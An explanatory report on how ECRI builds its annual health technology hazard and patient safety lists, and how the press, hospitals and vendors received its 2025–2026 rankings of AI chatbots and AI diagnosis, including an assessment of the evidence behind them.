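# How ECRI's AI hazard rankings have been received, used and criticised

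## What ECRI's lists measure and how they were received before AI led them

ECRI is an American nonprofit that works on patient safety. It tests medical devices, investigates accidents, reviews clinical evidence and collects reports of things that went wrong in hospitals. Each year it publishes two top-ten lists. The technology hazards list, which dates from 2008, covers dangers in the use of medical devices and other health technology. The patient safety list covers anything in health care that might harm patients, from staff shortages to drug labels, and ECRI issues it with an affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). AI topped the technology hazards list for 2025 and 2026 and the patient safety list for 2026. The meaning of those rankings depends on how ECRI decides them, and what happened to earlier entries provides a comparison.

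### ECRI and its members

According to ECRI's *About Us* page, the organisation has its origins in the 1963 death of a four-year-old boy, who died after a defibrillator failed in the emergency room. Joel Nobel, then an intern, had asked the hospital to repair it. The Emergency Care Research Institute, from which ECRI takes its name, was founded in 1968. ECRI now has about 250 staff. The US health department lists it as a Patient Safety Organization, a body to which hospitals can report harm in confidence under a 2005 federal law.

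Hospitals and health systems that join ECRI get safety guidance, evidence reviews and advice on choosing equipment. ECRI's *How to Become a Member* page put membership at more than 5,000 organisations. That figure predates April 2026, when ECRI moved its purchasing and recall-management services into a separate company, Staritas, with money from the investment firm Accel-KKR.

ECRI is not supposed to take any income from device makers. Its code of ethics, reproduced in Health Care Renewal's blog post *ECRI* (2010), ruled out grants, gifts and consulting work from device and drug companies. It also barred staff from owning shares in these companies, and ECRI checked employees' tax returns to enforce this. ECRI therefore has little reason to be lenient with manufacturers, but it sells safety services to the hospitals that read its lists.

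The amount that non-members can read has changed. In 2010 anyone who registered could download the whole technology hazards list, including its recommendations. By late 2013 ECRI Institute (2013), as it was then called, was giving away a 16-page brief and selling the longer version in its journal, *Health Devices*. The 2013 press release also advertised a consulting service for reviewing alarm safety, and alarms were that year's top hazard.

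Access is split in a similar way today. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief* is free, but only members get the full report and a "solutions kit" with step-by-step recommendations. The patient safety list is more open. ECRI offers that report for download on its *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns* page, with recommendations for each topic, though some of the linked tools need a login.

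(The year count causes some confusion. In the 2026 brief ECRI calls this the technology hazards list's 19th year. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the press release for the same list, has "18th", and so does ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* from the year before. The 2026 release probably repeats an old figure. Nineteenth is right if the 2008 list was the first.)

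### How ECRI chooses the technology hazards

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as a fault in a device or system, a design feature, or a method of use that might put patients or users at risk under certain circumstances. A product that works as its maker intended can therefore qualify if people use it dangerously, which is how general-purpose chatbots could rank first. ECRI limits the list to what it calls generic hazards, meaning risks that come with a type of technology, and excludes problems with a particular model or supplier.

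ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts first nominate hazards for the list. They draw on accident investigations, tests in ECRI's laboratory, hospital visits, published research, and conversations with the people who use, maintain, buy and sell the equipment. They also look at thousands of problem reports. Some come through the Problem Reporting Network, ECRI's confidential channel for device problems, and others from hospitals that share data with its Patient Safety Organization.

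Staff from across ECRI and its affiliates, together with outside advisers, then review the nominations and pick their top ten. ECRI uses their choices to settle the final list, weighing six factors:

- **Severity:** how likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death.
- **Frequency:** how likely the hazard is, and whether it occurs often.
- **Breadth:** whether many facilities are likely to face it, or whether one occurrence could spread to affect a great many people.
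- **Insidiousness:** whether the problem is hard to recognise, and whether it could set off further errors before anyone catches it.
- **Public profile:** whether the hazard has had, or is likely to get, attention from the media, regulators or accrediting agencies.
- **Preventability:** whether practical steps taken now could prevent the problem or reduce the risk.

Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other five factors is enough to justify an entry. Taken literally, this rule would admit a rare, fairly mild but preventable hazard just because newspapers were writing about it. ECRI gives no weights or scores in the brief, so an outsider cannot tell which factor justified a given entry or how close first and second place were.

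ECRI tells readers of the brief that the topics are not necessarily the problems people report most often or the ones with the worst consequences. The list reflects "our judgment about which risks should be given attention now". ECRI Institute's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2011* (2010) has nearly the same disclaimer. In an interview for *Alarms #1 tech risk despite focus, according to ECRI* (2013), Rob Schluth, who worked on the list, described a vote among experts and said the order came from ECRI's "internal judgment".

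The 2011 list, for example, put dose errors in radiation therapy first, although ECRI wrote that their incidence "appears to be low". ECRI suspected underreporting, but it ranked them first mainly because a wrong dose may go unnoticed until the patient has received it several times, and because treatment plans were getting more complex, with less room for error. It also pointed to new attention from safety organisations and the press, including a *New York Times* series that year. These are reasonable grounds for telling hospitals to check their radiotherapy departments, but they give no reason to believe that radiotherapy harmed more patients than anything else on the list.

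Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. "Data loss, system incompatibilities, and other health IT complications" ranked fifth on the 2011 list but was not on the 2012 list. James Keller, then ECRI's vice president for technology evaluation and safety, explained in CareCloud's *Top Health Technology Hazards* that ECRI still considered it a problem but had judged others more critical. One of those was poor management of changes to connected devices, which he thought could itself cause IT failures. A hazard can therefore move up or drop off the list even if the problem itself has not changed.

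### How the patient safety list differs

The procedure for the patient safety list appears broadly similar. ECRI describes it in the 2026 report, which a California hospital district reprinted in Tahoe Forest Hospital's *2026-05-27 Board Quality Committee Meeting* (2026). ECRI and ISMP staff propose topics and support them with research, event reports and ISMP's records of medication and vaccine errors. A multidisciplinary team then scores the evidence against criteria and ranks ten topics.

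For this list, ECRI and ISMP also invite nominations from the public and from members who read the previous year's report, and in 2025 ECRI held roundtables with senior health care executives whose concerns fed into the list. There are five criteria instead of six, leaving out preventability. That makes sense because the 2026 list includes federal funding cuts and the loss of rural services, which no hospital can prevent. ECRI also defines "profile" differently here, as whether the issue would put a lot of pressure on the organisation, with no mention of the media or regulators.

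The top concerns on the patient safety list have mostly been about people and institutions. From 2020 to 2025 they were, in order, missed and delayed diagnoses, racial and ethnic disparities, staffing shortages, the pediatric mental health crisis, the move of new clinicians from training into practice, and the dismissal of concerns raised by patients and families. No technology led the list in those years, so first place for AI in diagnosis was a change, although diagnosis itself had led in 2020.

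### Health IT in 2010

The fifth-place entry on the 2011 list warned that electronic health record systems could lose data, force repeat tests and even contribute to injury or death. At the time, the US government was paying hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Keller told the *Wall Street Journal*'s health blog that he and ECRI supported the push for digital systems, but that he worried the rush for federal incentives would lead people to overlook the problems. He was milder in Healthcare IT News' *HIT makes ECRI's top 10 list of hazardous technologies for 2011*, where he recommended the list as "a good place to start" for hospitals that needed help setting priorities.

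An HC Renewal contributor, who signed as "SS" and disclosed having written for an ECRI book, rejected that caution. SS quoted Keller's concern and replied, "It's not a 'concern' to me, it's a fact." Relying heavily on ECRI's independence and its conflict-of-interest rules, SS then argued against a fast national rollout with penalties for doctors who did not take part.

That argument has a gap. ECRI's independence is a good reason to think its experts were sincere and had no stake in selling software, but it does not make their judgment about priorities a measurement of harm. In the same post, SS quoted a 2009 Joint Commission warning that data on how often health IT caused adverse events were scarce. The blog had a stronger case for its narrower point that a government should be slow to compel the use of a technology whose risks nobody has counted. Fifth place on ECRI's list added only a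 little to that case, by showing that a well-informed organisation was also worried.

### Alarms and the Joint Commission

Clinical alarms stayed near the top of ECRI's technology hazards list longer than any other hazard. They ranked second for 2011 and first for 2012 and 2014. Monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps can produce several hundred alarm signals per patient per day, and most need no response. Staff stop noticing the alarms, turn them down or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

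The best-known figures come from a safety alert, the Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The Food and Drug Administration's device database recorded 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, but the periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added together. Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary, and it warned in a footnote against using its data to judge how common such events are. Even so, there was a body of reported deaths related to alarms, which SS could not point to for health IT.

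The former hospital chief executive who wrote the blog Running a Hospital read the 2014 list as a criticism of his own profession. He argued that changes in workflow could sharply reduce most of these hazards, so their persistence was "an indictment of the clinical and administrative leaders in many American hospitals". The charge partly reflects how ECRI chooses hazards, since it lists only those that someone can do something about, and any such list will look like a record of neglect. But independent evidence supported the charge on alarms. The Healthcare Technology Foundation had surveyed the field in 2005–2006 and again in 2011, and its president told Bassett, in *Taming Clinical Alarm Hazard*, that almost nothing had changed between the two surveys.

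He also found the ninth entry, complications from robotic surgery, awkward because he thought it was essentially about one company, Intuitive, and its da Vinci robot. ECRI's rule against naming suppliers does little to hide a supplier's identity when that supplier dominates the technology.

Alarms are also the best early test of whether a high rank changes anything. In June 2013 the Joint Commission approved a National Patient Safety Goal on alarms, which accredited hospitals must meet. From 2014 they had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, and from 2016 they needed policies and staff training for managing them. The approval came about seven months after ECRI published its 2013 list, though the timing may be a coincidence.

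*Alarm system safety* (2013), the Joint Commission's official rationale, cites ECRI's list. The first reason it gives for the renewed concern about alarms is that they had been "at or near the top" of the list for several years, and ECRI's 2013 list is the first item in its bibliography. George Mills, the Joint Commission's engineering director, told Bassett much the same when he explained the goal: "clinical alarms is always on the list."

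The list was only one of several reasons for the new alarm goal. The Joint Commission had a similar goal in 2003 and 2004, before ECRI's list existed, and retired it in 2005 because it believed the issue had received enough attention. Its rationale for the new goal also relied on press reports of deaths, its own 98 cases and the FDA's 566. In a survey, 90 percent of hospital respondents called alarm management a safety issue, but fewer than half of respondents had an organisation-wide process for it. Given this evidence, the Joint Commission might well have set the goal without ECRI's list.

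ECRI's other work probably had more influence than the ranking. In October 2011 it convened a summit on alarms with the Joint Commission, the FDA and two engineering associations. The Joint Commission described its new requirements as consistent with the actions the summit recommended, and the requirements also matched practices that ECRI and others had already suggested. The list helped keep alarms on the agenda, but much of what hospitals then had to do came from meetings and technical guidance.

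The Joint Commission's goal on alarms also influenced ECRI's ranking. When ECRI Institute kept alarms first for 2014, its three reasons were how common the hazard was, how serious the harm could be, and "the increased attention they will receive from the Joint Commission". ECRI's method allowed this, since public profile is one of its six factors. But ECRI's ranking had helped justify the goal, which then helped justify the next ranking. Alarms ranked first again for 2015, with the goal already in force. By then, according to AJMC's *Alarm hazards remain top safety concern in hospitals*, ECRI had narrowed the entry to how hospitals configure alarms.

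## How the press, hospitals and vendors took up the AI rankings, 2023 to 2026

AI ranked fifth on ECRI's technology hazards list for 2024. Over the next two years or so, AI entries topped that list twice and the patient safety list once. But the entries cover different risks, and their exact wording matters when judging how journalists and hospitals interpreted them.

### The AI entries

| Published | List | Entry | Rank |
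|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 February 2024 | Technology hazards, 2024 | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies | 5 |
| December 2024 | Technology hazards, 2025 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies | 1 |
| 10 March 2025 | Patient safety, 2025 | Insufficient governance of artificial intelligence | 2 |
| 21 January 2026 | Technology hazards, 2026 | Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare | 1 |
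| March 2026 | Patient safety, 2026 | Navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma | 1 |

The 2024 entry was about how hospitals manage AI. ECRI ranked it below medical devices that are hard to use at home, unclear cleaning instructions, drug compounding and environmental harm. AONL's *ECRI lists top technology hazards*, a notice for nurse leaders, repeated ECRI's warning that weak oversight could lead to inappropriate care decisions, along with its call for hospitals to set up AI governance programmes.

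The 2025 entry, which ranked first, was much broader. It covered AI for documentation and appointment scheduling as well as diagnosis, including software that falls outside medical device regulation. Wicklund (2024), in *AI Tagged as the Top Tech Hazard of 2025*, wrote that AI had "soared" from fifth place and took this as a sign of growing concern. It probably was, at least within ECRI, but the two entries differ so much in scope that the change in rank doesn't show that any one risk got worse.

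AI governance appeared again in March 2025, in second place on ECRI's patient safety list, but few people would have noticed. ECRI's press release, *'Dismissing Patient and Caregiver Concerns' Tops Annual List of Patient Safety Threats*, mentions AI only in the list itself, in one line, and is mostly about the first-place concern. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *'Medical gaslighting' tops patient safety concerns for 2025, ECRI warns*, also focused on first place. Yet ECRI had a striking figure for the AI entry, from a 2023 survey in which only 16 percent of hospitals had system-wide AI governance policies.

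The January 2026 chatbot entry narrowed the subject to general-purpose chatbots and how people use them. Two months later, ECRI put AI in diagnosis first on its patient safety list. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access, and surge in preventable diseases* described the concern as how to balance potential benefits and risks.

No technology hazards list for 2027 had turned up by early December 2026. ECRI published the previous list in late January, so the 2027 list may not be due yet.

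### Headlines

In its release, ECRI advised caution whenever a chatbot's answer could affect patient care, but did not tell people to stop using chatbots. It wrote that they "can provide valuable assistance" but can also give false information that leads to serious harm. At a webcast a week later, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that chatbots had not "suddenly turned dangerous". Blum reported in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report* that the problem was people coming to rely on answers that feel helpful and definitive.

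Some headlines accurately described the hazard as the misuse of chatbots, including Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* and Healthcare Innovation's *Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI's Health Technology Hazard List* (2026). Others presented the chatbots themselves as the danger, including Wicklund's *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List of Tech Hazards* (2026), although the article itself refers to misuse.

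The headline of Southwick (2026), *Chatbots rank as most dangerous healthcare hazard*, is wrong in two ways. ECRI's list covers only technology, and first place on it does not mean most dangerous. Later in the article, Schabacker tells Southwick, "We don't want to demonize chatbots for medical use."

Pennic (2026), in *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Care*, also changed the substance of ECRI's warning. ECRI had asked a chatbot about placing an electrode used in surgery, and wrote that following its wrong answer would leave the patient "at risk of burns", but Pennic wrote that the mistake "would cause severe patient burns". Pennic also attributed the ranking to the "latest data from ECRI", which makes an expert judgment sound like a measurement.

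Digital Health Insights' *Chatbots, cyber shutdowns ranked the highest patient safety risks in 2026* (2026) mixed up ECRI's two lists. The actual patient safety list came out about six weeks later and had no entry on shutdowns.

ECRI is partly to blame if editors shortened either entry, because it had already done so itself. The title of its January release includes "misuse", but the first sentence has the wording "Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots in healthcare top the 2026 list". The year before, it announced the entry "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies" under the title "Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list".

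Coverage of the 2025 list was calmer. Miliard's *A new risk atop ECRI's annual health tech hazards list* included ECRI's caveat about frequency and severity. MedTech Dive reported ECRI's view that AI has "tremendous potential value" if people still make the decisions.

Fierce Healthcare covered the diagnosis entry under the headline *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*. The headline had some basis in ECRI's warning that AI without strong safeguards can increase the risk of missed, delayed or incorrect diagnoses. But "AI-fueled misdiagnoses" suggests that such cases had been counted, and ECRI had called the topic a dilemma. The article is better than its headline because it draws on the report itself, describes the research ECRI relied on, including work on clinicians becoming less vigilant when they use AI, and quotes ECRI's call for a "balanced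 approach to adoption".

### Reprints and reporting

Much of the coverage of the chatbot ranking repeats the press release. At least four trade outlets ran it almost word for word: 24x7, TechNation, Respiratory Therapy and Age in Place Tech. Fierce Healthcare and Healthcare Innovation stayed close to it, and Today's Medical Developments' *Chatbot caution* condensed it for device manufacturers. Health Data Management's *AI chatbots pose an unregulated, unmanaged risk in healthcare* is also mostly the release, with some background on how hospitals use chatbots to answer calls and queries. A hospital executive who read several of these articles would still have heard from only one source, so the number of articles doesn't show how many people had looked into the matter and agreed.

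Southwick interviewed Schabacker, who suggested putting the same question to several chatbots. Schabacker said matching answers could still be wrong, but if the answers differ, "you're on the wrong track". Wicklund compared the list with earlier ones and thought the narrower wording of the 2026 entry might make room for more than one AI hazard in future lists. Blum reported from the webcast, where ECRI's staff said hospital employees also use chatbots to help with purchasing decisions and to write reports.

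Blum covers AI and patient safety for the Association of Health Care Journalists, and she told its members they could download ECRI's brief "to spur story ideas". Her post and Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026) both mention member surveys as a basis for the list, although ECRI names no such surveys when it explains its method in the brief. Blum also paraphrases a remark that the chatbots are not meant for health care, and Health Tech World quotes ECRI's Rob Schluth making the same remark in slightly different words.

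Large national outlets do not seem to have covered the ranking. MyChesCo, a local outlet in ECRI's home state of Pennsylvania, reported it in *AI Chatbots Named Top Health Tech Danger for 2026, Safety Group Warns*. A Washington Post story on the same subject, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in April, opened instead with a researcher who had asked five chatbots 250 health questions.

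As with alarms, attention of this kind could in principle help chatbots rank highly again, since public profile counts in ECRI's selection.

### Hospital associations and safety agencies

The American Hospital Association (AHA) was the most prominent hospital body to take up the rankings. In late March 2026 it published *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis*, a digest of ECRI's advice on AI in diagnosis that includes all 14 recommendations. ECRI advises hospitals, among other things, to assess how a tool fits into clinical work, define who is responsible for it, record when staff use it, watch for differences between groups of patients, and train people to report errors. The AHA added its own adoption figures, which show that the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their electronic records rose from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024.

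The AHA's summary did not discuss what the advice would cost or which parts should come first. It may also have altered one recommendation, saying that hospitals should obtain patients' informed consent to use AI in support of diagnosis. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) says the recommendation applies to *generative* AI and to uploading patient information. The difference is large for a hospital that already runs predictive software on most of its patients, so ECRI's report is the better source for anyone drafting a consent form.

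The most careful short account came from a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, in the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The agency explained that ECRI was not claiming that chatbots are inherently dangerous, and that "most urgent" does not have to mean most frequent or most severe. It also reported a limit that most of the trade press missed: ECRI had deliberately left out chatbots built for health care, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. (Its headline still dropped "misuse".)

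Advisory Board, a health care research and consulting firm, summarises ECRI's method and all ten entries in *The 10 biggest health technology hazards, according to ECRI* (2026), without adding any advice. Pennsylvania's hospital association, HAP, also reported the ranking in *AI Chatbots and other Emerging Health Tech Trends* (2026), but wrongly said that ECRI's report recommends "choosing chatbots wisely". ECRI advised *using* them more wisely. A hospital that carefully picks the best general-purpose chatbot can still have staff who believe everything it tells them.

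### How a hospital could act on the chatbot entry

In an article published shortly before the 2026 list, ECRI suggested that hospitals compare each hazard with their own risk register, discuss the list in safety committees, look for gaps and turn the findings into policy. The following example applies these steps to an imaginary community hospital, with invented details. The hospital is not an ECRI member, so it has only the free brief.

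ECRI notes in its brief that not every hazard applies everywhere, and encourages readers to judge hazards in their own setting by the same factors it uses. A hospital could start with an anonymous survey of what staff ask chatbots. Suppose they mention drafting letters, checking drug interactions, setting up equipment and choosing supplies. Letters are low risk if someone reads them before they go out. Equipment questions score high on severity, and also on insidiousness, because a wrong answer can look like a right one. Choosing supplies is riskier than it seems, because some chatbots in ECRI's tests recommended products that could hurt patients or staff. The hospital can ignore ECRI's public profile factor, which has no bearing on whether a patient gets hurt.

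Next, the hospital needs one person responsible for the risk. ECRI recommends an AI governance committee, but a committee that meets monthly is poorly suited to urgent problems, so the hospital names its chief medical information officer. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The same questions apply to chatbots, and here the officer can block one on the hospital's network without waiting for the committee.

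The use policy can be short. Staff may use an approved chatbot to brainstorm, get background information or have a complex topic explained, uses that ECRI's experts considered reasonable. If the answer could affect a patient's care, they must check it against the drug label or the manufacturer's manual, or with a colleague who knows the subject. They may not paste in patient information unless the patient has consented and the hospital has approved the tool. If they use AI to help make a diagnosis, they record this and how it affected their reasoning, as ECRI recommends in the patient safety report.

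Training would be better if nurses, pharmacists and engineers put questions from their own work to the approved chatbot and then looked up the answers. A slide that says chatbots make mistakes probably won't achieve much. ECRI also offers a recorded webcast on safeguards and governance.

Every three months, and whenever the supplier changes the model, a pharmacist and a clinical engineer audit the chatbot by asking it the same fifty questions and marking the answers. The owner reviews any incident reports that mention a chatbot and repeats the staff survey once a year.

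This plan is limited because the hospital cannot see what staff ask chatbots on their own devices. The audit will therefore reveal more about the approved chatbot than about the misuse that ECRI ranked first. Patients who consult a chatbot at home are even harder for the hospital to monitor. ECRI also writes in the brief that an engineering solution that eliminates a hazard is always preferable to training that can only warn of it. A hospital doesn't design the chatbots, so it has to rely mostly on training.

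Cost is less of an obstacle for this entry than for AI in general. Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare industry needs to get a grip on AI governance in 2025* reported experts' view that usually only large academic centres and other well-funded organisations can monitor AI continuously, and that small and rural hospitals lack the staff and money to vet new tools. Most hospitals could manage fifty questions a quarter, but fewer could run the continuous checks on a diagnostic system that the patient safety entry would call for.

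### Vendors

ECRI encourages hospitals to use its technology hazards list to ask suppliers how they are addressing a hazard through redesign, usability testing or better training materials. That makes sense for an infusion pump but works less well for the chatbot entry, because many of the chatbots are consumer products that staff use without any contract between the hospital and the developer.

Outsource Accelerator, a website about outsourcing, made the clearest commercial use of the ranking. It cited the chatbot entry in support of hiring offshore and onshore teams to review AI-generated responses. It fairly presented "ECRI's message" as being that AI "cannot replace human judgment", then argued that scaling AI safely requires "human-supervised operations". ECRI does want knowledgeable people to check chatbot answers, but it recommended that health systems use governance committees, clinician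 training and audits, not outsourced review teams.

AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, wrote in an article about the ranking that the scale of chatbot use had turned the hazard from "theoretical" to "operational". EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, written for investors and marketers, treated the ranking as news with implications for AI companies.

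In none of these cases did a maker of electronic records or diagnostic software change a product because of ECRI's list. Health Data Management reported that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health before ECRI published the 2026 ranking, so it was not a response to that ranking. Vendors may well cite the list when they answer hospitals' purchasing questionnaires, but those answers are usually private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about whether they do.

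### Evidence of change

The rankings reached hospital managers through the AHA and Advisory Board, and at least one board committee, at the Tahoe Forest hospital district, had the full 2026 patient safety report in its meeting papers. Endorsement of the rankings is harder to find. The AHA presented ECRI's recommendations as a guide to safe use, which implies approval of the advice, but neither it nor the Massachusetts agency argued that AI deserved first place.

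ECRI wrote in January 2026 that its technology hazards list had "shaped risk-management strategies worldwide" for nearly two decades and that many organisations build it into their annual safety goals, but it named no hospital and cited no study. No published hospital account or outcome study appears to show that an AI ranking changed practice or reduced harm. By contrast, the Joint Commission did cite ECRI's list in a written rationale on alarms.

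A hospital that set up an AI committee in 2026 might have done so without ECRI's ranking. Dyrda (2026) gathered the views of health IT leaders in September for *The most dangerous trends in health IT*, and they pointed to AI outpacing governance, security and workforce readiness. Many of them probably had their own reasons to think so, from running these systems every day. To separate ECRI's influence from that experience, a researcher would need evidence such as committee minutes citing the ranking as the reason for a new policy, and error counts from before and after that policy. Such counts barely exist, and in August ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to capture AI errors in patient care and called for more data on them.

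## Are the AI rankings evidence-based or alarmist?

The public evidence supports ECRI's warning that people can be harmed by trusting chatbots. It doesn't show that chatbots harm more patients than the nine hazards below them on the 2026 list, but ECRI never claimed that. ECRI has published little that would help an outsider understand why it ranked chatbots first.

### ECRI's chatbot tests

ECRI tested widely available general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. It did not test medical products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

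ECRI describes only one exchange in detail in its public material. Surgeons use electric current to cut tissue and stop bleeding, and a return electrode, usually a large adhesive pad, carries the current back to the machine. ECRI asked whether the pad could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and one chatbot wrongly said it could. Bone close under the skin can cause poor contact, which concentrates the current and can cause a burn. The example is a good one because a busy nurse might ask this question and the wrong answer sounds ordinary. ECRI also mentions incorrect diagnoses, unnecessary tests, poor-quality supplies and invented body parts, but not the questions that led to them.

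Neither the free brief nor the press release gives the model versions, the number of prompts or the share of wrong answers. ECRI doesn't name the chatbot that got the electrode question wrong either. The members-only report may have more of this information. A correct answer from a chatbot to the same question today would prove little, since the product, version and wording might all differ from ECRI's.

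### Critics and developers

No named critic appears to have published a sustained case against the chatbot ranking, and no AI developer appears to have replied to it publicly. The objections below are therefore tests of ECRI's stated method and don't come from any particular critic.

Developers have commented on medical use in other contexts. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. A company spokesman responded that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). Anthropic similarly told Scientific American, for *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*, that Claude "is not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses".

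Both statements are close to ECRI's own advice, which may be why neither company disputed it. The word "misuse" probably suits the companies too, since it puts much of the responsibility on the user.

TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) discussed the ranking alongside the January launches of health products by OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and said ECRI's warning applied to "those chatbots". This was wrong for at least ChatGPT Health, which ECRI had excluded.

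### Examples without error rates

One dangerous answer shows that a chatbot can be wrong, but not how often. A hospital should worry far more if ECRI got that answer after ten questions than after ten thousand.

ECRI can partly answer this criticism by pointing to its disclaimer about frequency and severity. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* also says only that chatbot answers can be incorrect "on occasion", and the page for its webcast, ECRI's *The Misuse of AI Chatbots in Healthcare*, calls the answers "fast and often useful". So ECRI didn't exaggerate the error rate. But it must know roughly how many questions it asked, and it could easily publish the number.

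Other researchers have published error rates for chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. Among 50 responses from each product to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 percent and Grok 4.1 in 22 percent. Those differences matter to a hospital deciding which chatbot to approve, but they would not appear in ECRI's rankings, because its rule is to describe generic hazards without naming products.

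ECRI's exclusions don't show that the medical products are safe. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions. In 52 percent of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure to get checked within a day or two. The researchers designed this as a stress test, so the error rate in real emergencies may differ. Still, the result is worse than any ECRI has published about the chatbots it did test.

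Warning people before anyone has counted the harm can also be reasonable. If a patient stays at home because of a chatbot's answer and then arrives at hospital very ill, the hospital will probably record a late arrival and never learn about the chatbot. ECRI ranked radiotherapy errors first for 2011 on similar grounds. Following such a warning takes little effort when the advice is to check an answer with someone who knows. But the same argument applies to almost any plausible hazard that is hard to detect, so it can justify listing chatbots but not ranking them first.

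### Publicity and income

ECRI considers a hazard's public profile when ranking it, so public attention can raise a hazard's rank, which then draws more attention, as happened with alarms. ECRI could fairly answer that public attention is useful information for hospitals, because they need to prepare for risks that regulators or reporters are about to ask about.

ECRI's single ranking mixes a hazard's public profile with the chance that a patient gets hurt, which are different reasons to act. ECRI could address most of this objection by publishing a second ranking that leaves out public profile.

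ECRI also sells safety services to hospitals, so a frightening headline might bring in business. Its conflict-of-interest rules do little to address this incentive because they cover money from device makers, not from hospitals.

However, this incentive exists for all ten hazards. ECRI can sell guidance on cleaning instruments as well as on chatbots, although AI guidance is probably easier to sell at the moment. The incentive might make the whole list more alarming, but it does not explain the order well, and there is no public evidence that income influenced the order.

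### Chatbots and tubing compared

Tubing misconnections, fifth on the 2026 list, show that a hazard's rank is a poor guide to the deaths it causes. Many medical tubes and syringes share one type of connector, the Luer lock, so staff can mistakenly attach a feeding tube to a line that runs into a vein. Patients have died when liquid food entered their bloodstream this way. Manufacturers already sell connectors that fit only the correct line, but US hospitals have been slow to adopt them.

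The table scores both hazards from 1 to 5 on each of ECRI's factors, where 5 is the strongest reason to rank a hazard highly. The scores are illustrative because ECRI doesn't publish any. The scores for frequency and breadth take account of a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). In that poll, 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. For tubing, ECRI lists an ISMP survey article on misconnections with the words "common and underreported" in its title.

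| Factor | Chatbot misuse | Tubing misconnections |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: some wrong answers could kill, most would not | 5: patients have died |
| Frequency | 4: very wide use, with some wrong answers | 3: common, but far fewer occasions |
| Breadth | 5: staff and patients almost everywhere | 3: many hospitals, one patient at a time |
| Insidiousness | 5: a wrong answer reads like a right one | 3: the wrong tube fits, but staff can trace the line |
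| Public profile | 5: constant news coverage | 2: little coverage |
| Preventability | 3: mostly training and checking | 5: safer connectors are on sale |
| **Total** | **25** | **21** |

With all criteria weighted equally, chatbots score 25 and tubing scores 21. Without public profile, the scores are 20 and 19. If severity then counts double, tubing leads by 24 to 23.

The severity score for chatbots is also debatable. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment because of AI-generated evidence that he had a different complication. Someone who gave that case more weight might raise the severity score from 3 to 4, which would put chatbots back in the lead, 25 to 24.

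None of these totals uses a count of deaths. ECRI's experts could know that tubing has killed more people and still reasonably put chatbots first, because so many people use chatbots and their errors are hard to spot. They could also have ranked tubing above chatbots without breaking ECRI's rules.

### Benefits for patients

None of the six factors covers benefits. That is reasonable for a list of hazards, and ECRI does acknowledge that chatbots can help. But anyone deciding whether to use a chatbot, or whether to discourage patients from using one, needs to know the benefits as well as the risks.

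Laura Adams, who advises the National Academy of Medicine on AI, told Scientific American that access to care is "at crisis level" and that for many people the alternative to a chatbot may be no care at all. "It's better than nothing," she said. ECRI sees poor access as a reason for more concern, because patients who can't see a doctor are more likely to rely on a chatbot instead. The two views are compatible, since patients with no other source of advice may benefit more than others from a good answer but also be less likely to notice a bad one.

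Researchers have tested whether chatbots are better than nothing. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models chose correctly in 57.8 to 76.0 percent of cases, and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4 percent. The models had a modest advantage, but a patient still has to read the answer and decide what to do.

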